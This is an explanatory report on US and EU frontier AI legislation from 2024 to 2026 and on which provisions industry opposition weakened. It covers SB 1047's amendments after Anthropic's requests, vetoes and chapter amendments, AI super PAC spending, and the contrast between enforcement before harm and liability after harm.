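# Which provisions of frontier AI bills drew the most effective opposition

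## The bills, who wrote them and who fought them

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws that regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since 2024, and California's governor vetoed an earlier, much stricter bill. The American laws all require large developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Many first drafts went much further, with provisions for outside audits, shutdown capabilities, new state agencies and lawsuits before any harm had occurred. Companies, investors and trade associations opposed much of this, and a good part of it was removed before enactment, though how much of the removal was due to their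 opposition is disputed.

### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output.

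The weights start out random. In training, the developer's computers feed the network text, have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. After trillions of tokens, the network can write software or explain chemistry. Nobody programs these abilities in or can reliably identify them by examining the weights, so developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it.

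This makes laws hard to draft, because drafters have to say which models count as frontier models before their abilities are known. Most of the bills use the amount of training computation as a proxy for ability, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Researchers estimate it using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26.

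Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, costs far less than the original training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) compared the two in its analysis of SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. Leaked specifications, which the committee considered plausible but not certain, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is some 65 million times less text. Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore alter it cheaply and remove its safeguards. Customers of a closed model can reach it only through the developer's servers, but anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. The copies and modified versions are called derivative models, and who should be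 responsible for them became one of the longest disputes over these bills.

### Why legislators feared catastrophic harm

SB 1047 covered three kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and models that on their own initiative do what would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. The last two counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Later laws kept most of this list and changed the figures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois set its threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property damage above $1 billion.

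Much of the alarm came from inside the industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and noted that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computation that would bring them under the bill. Its argument for acting anyway, taken from the Center for a New American Security, was that models improve and spread faster than legislatures work, so a law passed only after concrete harm occurs will come too late. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill should have regulated high-risk uses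 of the technology rather than the technology itself.

In 2024, the argument was about predicted dangers. By April 2026, there was more solid evidence of the cyber risks. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. CSIS reports that this led the Trump administration, which had until then firmly favored deregulation, to consider government review of models before release, though the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Mythos is much weaker evidence for the fears about biological weapons or loss of control.

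A state that wants to guard against such events can sue or penalize a developer for a breach before it injures anyone, which is enforcement before harm. Or it can rely on liability after harm, where a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person in its position would have taken. A transparency-style law requires developers to publish and report their safety practices but does not prescribe what those practices must be.

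### The bills in order

The EU legislated first. Its AI Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process. The Act, which became law in June 2024, requires technical documentation and a copyright policy from every provider of such models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act words these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail.

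Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047 with three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The June 2024 version required safety measures before training and risk assessments before release, and created a state office to oversee them. It also covered operators of large computing clusters. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous," but experts who spoke to CSIS said that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting among other things that it classified models by size and cost.

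Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it much narrower than SB 1047. The Senate had passed it 37–0, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with bills in New York and Michigan and found a shift across the three states toward transparency and away from liability, which it attributed partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

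New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, came from Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes that became law on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It closely resembles the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer complies. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three statutes together form a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models everywhere.

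Congress has debated several frontier AI bills and passed none. In September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On November 20, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed in the next Congress.

### Who took which side

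Trade associations made up most of the formal opposition to SB 1047. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The list also included a land title association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which had no obvious stake in frontier models, so the number of opponents is a poor measure of how many organizations the bill would have affected. The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, called the requirements vague and sometimes technically infeasible, and objected to making developers liable for failing to foresee misuse by others. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest incumbents.

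No major AI developer appears on either side of that list. The companies took public positions later that summer, and they disagreed.

- **OpenAI** had advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, on the ground that such rules belonged at the federal level. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act it voiced support and again asked for a federal law. By June 2026 it was proposing what it called "reverse federalism," which, as Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.
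- **Anthropic** first asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then, after Wiener had made many of them, told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In July 2025 it published a transparency proposal of its own, meant for legislators. It endorsed SB 53 that September and welcomed the RAISE Act.
- **Google** opposed SB 1047 but signed the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.
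- **Meta**, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the Code, which it said went beyond the AI Act.

Andreessen Horowitz was the most persistent opponent among venture investors. It campaigned against SB 1047 and criticized SB 53 for letting states lead on what it considered a national matter. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) lists the firm and Meta among the funders of political groups that aim to elect opponents of strict regulation. One such group made Bores its first target. But two small venture funds, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, registered in support of SB 1047.

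Researchers were divided over SB 1047. Those who worked with open-weight models feared that it would hold them responsible for versions they had never seen, or force them to build in a kill switch. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned publicly that it would harm academic and open-source work. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU Code, where he defended outside evaluation of models against industry objections.

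Safety groups sponsored SB 1047 and supplied many of its registered supporters. They were less satisfied with its successor, SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that Congress should not copy California, and presented the RAISE Act as a better model in the form the legislature had passed, which barred the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Digital rights organizations took positions between support and opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Among unions, SEIU California, which represents service workers, registered its support for the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it.

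Party was a poor predictor of politicians' positions. Some of the most damaging opposition to SB 1047, a Democrat's bill in a Democratic state, came from Democrats in Congress. Eight of California's House members asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it. Two years later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill that included audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In a letter released in November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told party leaders that the Senate was moving too slowly (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 despite the Trump administration's general opposition to state laws on AI developers. At the signing, Pritzker blamed Washington's inaction on lawmakers "captive to special interests," the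 Springfield Business Journal reported.

### Vetoes and chapter amendments

Opponents of a California bill can lose every vote in the legislature and still stop the bill by persuading the governor to veto it. When a bill passes at the end of the session, the governor has about a month to sign or veto it and cannot edit it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so since 1979. The veto of SB 1047 stood even though the Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, far more than two thirds.

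New York's governor cannot edit an ordinary bill either, but can negotiate changes to it before signing. The legislature usually finishes in June and may send a bill to the governor at any time before the end of the year. In the meantime, the governor's staff can tell the sponsors which changes would avert a veto. If the sponsors agree, the governor signs the original text, and early the next year both houses pass a second bill that amends the first. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. Sponsors can refuse the changes and risk a veto, but few do.

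The RAISE Act took nine months to go from passage to final text. Companies could lobby throughout, mostly in private, and the legislature never voted separately on each concession. The name RAISE Act therefore refers to two different texts, and praise or criticism from 2025 is usually about the version first passed.

Illinois gives a more open version of this power to its governor, who can return a bill with specific recommended changes. Pritzker did not use that power on SB 315, which he signed ten days after receiving it. The EU has no single official with a veto, but companies got a comparable second chance when the Code of Practice was drafted, because the Act had left the details open.

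**Status of the main measures on December 5, 2026**

| Measure | Passed | Signed or vetoed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024 | No veto stage | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Not legislation | Voluntary |
| California SB 1047 | August 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Dead |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Signed September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
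| New York RAISE Act | June 2025 | Signed December 2025; chapter amendments signed March 27, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Sent to governor June 26, 2026 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Federal frontier AI bills | None | None | Under debate in Congress |

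## How to tell whether opposition defeated a provision

A sponsor may drop a provision because it is unworkable or too expensive, or because the bill's own supporters asked for the change. Many provisions that opponents of SB 1047 attacked later disappeared from California's bills, but that alone does not show that the opponents got rid of them.

Opposition to a provision was effective if four conditions hold: the provision appeared in a published draft, an identifiable opponent objected to it before the text changed, the text moved in the direction the opponent wanted, and the sponsor would probably have kept the provision without the objection. Dated drafts and letters can settle the first three. Nobody can observe what the sponsor would otherwise have done, but evidence can still count against the fourth. For example, if supporters had asked for the same change, the opponents deserve less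 of the credit.

### Five outcomes

A contested provision can end in one of five ways:

- Removed. The provision is gone and nothing replaces it. SB 1047 at first required developers and cloud companies to charge uniform prices, and Wiener deleted the requirement in August 2024.
- Narrowed. The provision stays but covers fewer companies or situations. In the same amendments, Wiener limited most civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk.
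- Turned into a disclosure duty. The developer must describe what it does but may choose what to do. SB 1047 required a yearly independent audit, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess risks.
- Kept. CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, is in both SB 1047 and SB 53.
- Removed and later enacted elsewhere. Illinois made the yearly independent audit law in 2026.

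The mandatory audit appears twice because whether it counts as defeated depends on the cutoff date. In September 2025 it looked defeated, but ten months later it was law in another state.

A veto is also weak evidence that opposition defeated any particular provision, because it rejects the whole bill. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 ended even the parts that its critics liked. In an August 19 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the House of Representatives, urged the Assembly to reject the bill but supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, both of which returned in SB 53. A governor's explanation may not help much either. Newsom faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but the blogger thezvi argued that he would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. The provisions that the sponsor leaves out of the next bill are better evidence,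 although he may drop one because he fears a second veto, not because anyone lobbied him.

### How political scientists measure influence

Lobbying researchers have the same difficulty establishing causation. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) compares three methods: preference attainment, process tracing and attributed influence.

Preference attainment compares the outcome with what a group wanted. In one version that Dür describes, researchers place the group's preferred position (g), the starting position (s) and the final position (f) on a scale and calculate

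influence = |g − s| − |g − f|

A positive score means the outcome moved toward what the group wanted. Suppose no law is 0, the first draft of a bill is 10, and the enacted law is 4. A company that wanted no law scores 10 − 4 = 6.

This method can detect influence that left no visible trace, such as a private phone call to a governor. But it also counts outcomes that a group liked but did not cause, so Dür expects it to overestimate influence. It depends on stated positions, which may be bargaining positions. A simple count also treats every issue as equally important, but a group that wins on only a fifth of the issues may still be powerful if that fifth contains everything it cares about.

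How successful opposition appears also depends on the baseline. The company in the example gained six points compared with the first draft, but if the bill would otherwise have failed, the company ended up four points worse off than with no law. Political scientists call the result of failing to agree the reversion point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbying success depend on whether researchers take the reversion point into account.

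In process tracing, researchers reconstruct the steps between a group's demand and the decision: whom the group met, what it asked for, how officials responded, and whether it was satisfied with the result. This lets them rule out other explanations. The method works badly when the important conversations were private, as most were over New York's RAISE Act, because researchers may conclude that a group had no influence when they only lack evidence of it. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence.

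It can also overlook groups that had no need to lobby. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) analyzed a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The survey measured leaders' perceptions and covered a very different subject, but large companies could similarly get what they want from AI bills with little lobbying if sponsors leave out provisions they expect those companies to fight.

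Researchers measure attributed influence by asking participants or expert observers who had influence. This method is simple and can cover every channel of influence, but it measures perceptions, and participants may have reasons to mislead. There is plenty of such testimony about SB 1047. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted Wiener saying that the August changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders." Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* linked the end of uniform pricing to feedback from startups and larger companies. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He and Wiener were trying to win votes and had good reason to advertise their concessions. Committee staff in the California State Assembly, who had less stake in the outcome, also gave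 opponents' concerns as the reason for later changes to SB 53 in their analysis of that bill.

Dür recommends combining methods, since the errors of preference attainment and process tracing tend to run in opposite directions.

### Anthropic's fifteen requests

SB 1047 is an unusually good test case because one company put its requests in writing shortly before the text changed. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee for six major and nine minor changes, and promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of them. Wiener's amendments followed on August 15.

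The table compares Anthropic's letter with California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as the legislature passed it at the end of August, and with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), enacted a year later. The major requests come first. "Yes" means that the text does all or nearly all of what Anthropic asked, or lacks the provision Anthropic objected to. The Frontier Model Division was a state office that earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have created.

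| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after August 2024 amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored safety frameworks, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly | Yes |
| Make the quality of a safety framework a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and its power to set standards | Partly | Yes |
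| Delete uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Yes | Yes |
| Delete identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | No | Yes |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the safety framework | No | Partly |
| Relax the demand for precise, reproducible test procedures | Partly | Yes |
| Make sure the bill does not block outside testing of untested models | Yes | Yes |
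| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from the harms covered, and delete the catch-all category | No | Yes |
| Publish a redacted safety framework instead of filing documents with the state | Partly | Yes |
| Drop whistleblower duties that cover contractors and subcontractors | Partly | Yes |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly | No |
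| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly | Yes |
| Extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | No | Yes |

The August text fully met four of Anthropic's 15 requests, partly met seven and left four unmet. If a partial success counts as half, Anthropic got 7.5. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached a similar judgment in an August 21 letter to Newsom, describing the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024).

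SB 53 looks like a much bigger success, with twelve requests met, one partly met and two unmet. A stricter reader might lower the first mark, because SB 53 also penalizes developers for failing to file certain reports. A larger problem is that the count weights every request equally. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic called liability after harm the core of its proposal. The state would let developers decide what went into their safety frameworks, but a developer whose poor framework contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. SB 53 gives developers that freedom but doesn't include the liability rule. Anthropic may no longer have minded, since by mid-2025 it was promoting its own transparency proposal.

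The changes to SB 1047's perjury clause and the power to delete models can't be credited to Anthropic alone, because Andreessen Horowitz also attacked both provisions. Anthropic's more distinctive requests are better evidence of its influence. It asked for the quality of a developer's safety framework to count in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the amended bill listed that as the first factor. It also proposed a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and the amendments used the same figure, though without the 10% alternative. The wording and timing make Anthropic's influence on these two points likely. The evidence for its influence on SB 53 is much weaker, because Wiener wrote that bill after a veto and an expert report, either of which could explain why he left so much out.

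### Opposition after the amendments

Anthropic's July letter attributed the broad opposition to SB 1047 largely to provisions that did little to prevent catastrophes. If so, removing or narrowing those provisions should have reduced the opposition. But OpenAI came out against the bill six days after the amendments, and Lofgren, Eshoo, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta still opposed it. Perhaps the provisions were only a convenient target for people who would have opposed any such bill.

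There is good evidence that the provisions mattered. Anthropic had said in advance which changes would alter its position, Wiener made about half of them, and within a month the company moved from withholding support to cautious approval. Lofgren and Eshoo remained opposed but praised the public reporting that Wiener had added in August, the whistleblower protections, and CalCompute. These elements later made up most of SB 53. OpenAI voiced support for New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after Hochul had negotiated changes to it. It would have had no reason to do so if it objected to every state law on frontier models regardless of content.

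On the other side, OpenAI's letter of August 21 (OpenAI, 2024) argued for federal rules on grounds of national security and competitiveness, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It asked for no amendments. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision." He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and oversight to a state board. Its complaint was that these were state bodies, which redrafting the state bill could not have fixed.

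Lofgren and Eshoo likewise objected to the bill's "underlying construct." They thought the tests and standards for judging whether a model is safe were too undeveloped to support a restrictive law, and that California should defer to Congress. They also expected the bill to discourage developers from releasing open-weight models.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out its objections on August 2, two weeks before the amendments. Some concerned provisions that Wiener then removed or changed, including the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division's wide discretion over which models the bill would cover. Others applied to the bill as a whole. The firm argued that SB 1047 violated the Constitution because its burdens on interstate commerce exceeded its benefits to California. It put those benefits at "essentially nil," so almost any burden would have been too much. Its later criticism of SB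 53, a far narrower bill, is consistent with its opposing any state regulation of frontier models.

The opponents differed in how far amendments could change their positions. Anthropic was bargaining over the provisions. OpenAI objected in 2024 mainly to regulation at the state level, and Andreessen Horowitz had both specific complaints and a general one. But an opponent's motives don't determine whether its arguments worked. Andreessen Horowitz might never have supported any version of SB 1047, yet its attack on the perjury clause could still be one of the reasons Wiener dropped it. When opponents still object after an amendment, the amendment has failed to win their support, but their opposition may well have brought it about.

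### Lobbying and campaign spending

Spending is a poor measure of influence. Dür cites an American project that followed 98 issues and found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success. Lobbying disclosures are also too coarse. Companies that employ lobbyists in California must report their total spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill or provision.

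Campaign money is easier to follow. Most of it passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network in the AI industry, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred an associated nonprofit from using its donations for elections, though Amodei personally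 gave $1 million to the network.

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Estimates of the spending in his favor vary with the groups included. Stan gives about $15 million for Public First, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favor AI safety.

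Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. It is hard to call this a victory over AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged after winning to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. Lasher had also been the favorite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also rejected the idea that the super PAC's money had simply worked.

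The general election went worse for the industry. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina. Across the cycle, AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races, most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losing candidates.

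The spending may have been meant more to deter other politicians than to win seats. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they may become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. Bores also told reporters during the campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers (Newsday, 2026).

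Deterrence of this kind is difficult to detect, because its main effect would be to stop bills from being introduced. Hochul signed the final changes to the RAISE Act in March 2026, so Bores's defeat in June cannot explain what the law lost. The threat of spending could have played a part, since Leading the Future already existed while Hochul was negotiating. In Illinois, the legislature sent SB 315 to Pritzker three days after Bores's primary with its mandatory audit intact, and he signed it.

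## Enforcement before harm and liability after it

Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about when the state could act against a developer. Both sides often called this "liability," but the frontier bills contain four separate powers, and opponents were much more successful against some than others. Suppose a developer tests a model poorly and releases it anyway.

- **Penalties for unsafe conduct.** The state fines the developer because its precautions fell short of a legal standard, although nobody has been hurt.
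- **Penalties for false or missing disclosures.** The state fines the developer for failing to publish a safety framework or for lying about it. The quality of the precautions doesn't matter.
- **Court orders to prevent harm.** A judge orders the developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The developer pays no fine, but losing a product can cost far more than one.
- **Liability after harm.** The model contributes to an injury, and the developer pays for the damage.

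Only liability has to wait for an injury, though the prospect of it may change a developer's behavior long before.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

SB 1047's safety standard became weaker twice. Early drafts let developers skip most of the bill's duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, one that could enable catastrophic harm. In the June 5, 2024 draft, the California Legislature replaced this with "reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability, and specified that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

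Developers had to decide whether they qualified for this exemption before they trained the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called that a catch-22, because a developer can only test a model by training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint in its analysis for the June 18 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and agreed that the timing made little sense. But it resolved the problem by abolishing the exemption, which made the bill stricter by leaving every developer above the threshold with the full set of duties.

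The committee kept the requirement that a safety framework provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In August, Wiener changed the standard to reasonable care. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm.

Assurance depends on what a developer can show about its model, while care depends on how the developer behaved. A company could run every known test, bring in outside experts, and still not know whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. It would have been careful, but it could not give much assurance. Its framework would probably have failed under the June wording. It might have passed under the August wording, although a court could also decide that a careful company would not release the model without knowing.

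The August text gave courts four factors to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's framework, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the frameworks of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### The release ban in SB 1047

The June 5 draft directed developers to "refrain" from training a model, or putting one into widespread use, if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection consulted a dictionary and concluded that "refrain" might require developers only to try their best. It replaced the clause on widespread use with a plain prohibition and dropped the clause on training.

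The August amendments kept the ban but changed which risks and uses it covered. In June it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" catastrophic harm. The version the California Legislature passed said "will cause or materially enable," which is harder to prove. But the June version covered only commercial or public use, while the final one covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that used a dangerous model only internally, for example to write software, could therefore have broken the law.

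No state office had to approve a release. Developers would judge the risk themselves, and the attorney general could challenge their judgment in court. The ban did not mention care, so a developer that had taken every sensible precaution could in principle still violate it. How often that would have happened depends on the meaning of "unreasonable," which the bill did not define.

### Fines and court orders before and after August 2024

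The August amendments to SB 1047 ended most use of fines before harm but did the opposite for court orders, although they are often described as ending enforcement before harm.

According to the committee's June analysis, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation. Damages and orders to shut down a model were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The analysis is unclear about whether that condition also applied to ordinary injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something.

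In August, Wiener applied the harm condition to fines and removed it from injunctions, so the attorney general could seek an injunction against any violation. Developers could now generally be fined only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be catastrophic. A few fines still required no harm, but most of those applied to auditors and operators of computing clusters. The blogger thezvi read the bill the same way in *Guide to SB 1047*, saying that a careless developer that had hurt nobody faced only an injunction.

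| Power | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine a developer for unsafe conduct | No harm needed | Harm or imminent threat needed | Only for breaking its own safety framework; no harm needed |
| Fine a developer for false or missing disclosures | No harm needed | Harm or imminent threat needed | No harm needed |
| Obtain a court order | Harm or imminent threat needed for at least some orders | No such condition | Not in the penalty section |
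| Recover damages after harm | Yes | Yes, including punitive damages | No new liability |

Amodei noticed the change, but he warned in Anthropic's August letter to Newsom that the attorney general could still enforce the whole bill through injunctions before any harm had occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach." Calvin thought the risk was small because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

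Calvin's account of the general rule is right, but it understates the state's advantage. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government will probably win a suit to stop violations of a law that expressly provides for injunctions, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions, so Amodei had reason to be concerned.

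Wiener gave developers more on fines than Anthropic had requested. The company's July letter accepted penalties, even before any harm occurred, for developers that failed to publish a safety framework or lied about it. Under the August text, the main penalty clause covered this conduct only if someone was hurt or in imminent danger.

The limit on fines is one of the opposition's better-documented successes. It followed Anthropic's request within weeks, and Calvin gave "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement" as the reason.

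### The case against enforcement before harm

Anthropic made the most careful version of the case against enforcement before harm in its July letter. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials would require the wrong ones and lock in poor methods. It also argued that the threat of liability would deter developers anyway.

Anthropic argued that best practices were unknown, citing its own experience. Its safety framework was less than a year old, and although its leaders had spent months drafting it, they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The argument was fair for testing for dangerous abilities in 2024. It was less true of cybersecurity, which the bill also required and which other industries had practiced for decades.

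The same ignorance makes liability harder to apply. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, a court has to work out what a careful developer would have done. It does this after a disaster, when the warning signs look more obvious than they did at the time. Courts can compare the developer with its competitors, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most tugs had none.

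Anthropic also expected this premise to stop being true. Amodei's August letter said that prescriptive rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark passed in August 2026.

One objection to the bill was that officials would choose wrongly. Anthropic pointed out that the proposed Frontier Model Division had no experience building frontier models and had a broad, vague mandate. By then, however, the bill left most choices to developers. The June 5 draft had required developers to implement all applicable official guidance and industry best practice, but after the committee's changes they wrote their own safety frameworks and only had to consider official guidance. The state could still misjudge whether a framework was good enough.

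Developers make mistakes too, and commercial pressure biases them toward releasing too early. Anthropic conceded in its letter that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. A useful analysis would therefore compare officials, who know less, with companies, which have more to gain from taking the risk, but it examined only the officials.

Anthropic argued that rules would lock in poor methods, comparing safety frameworks to "wet clay." Its best example was the requirement to describe tests in reproducible detail before training, because a training run might last months and better tests could appear in that time. Wiener largely accepted this point, and his August amendments required developers to record specific tests before release instead of before training.

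Liability can cause lock-in as well. If courts compare a developer's framework with those of its competitors, the safest legal strategy is to copy them. Still, a company can abandon a bad industry practice without waiting for a legislature or agency to act, so detailed rules probably carry a greater risk of lock-in.

Liability also deters. Anthropic proposed that developers with poor frameworks share liability even when someone else had misused the model. This would give developers, who know their systems better than any official does, a reason to look for the best precautions. The company added that honest skeptics of catastrophic risk could decline to take precautions "at their own peril." But most of the harm would fall on other people, and a skeptic who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at zero expects to pay nothing, however strict the liability.

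In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared safety regulation with liability and found that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than officials do. It is also usually cheaper to administer. Regulation works better when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI meets a condition for each approach, because developers know more about the risks than officials do and may be unable to pay for the harm.

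### When damage exceeds what a company can pay

If a catastrophe has probability p and causes harm H, the expected harm to society is p × H. A company with assets A can lose at most A, so its expected loss is p × min(H, A).

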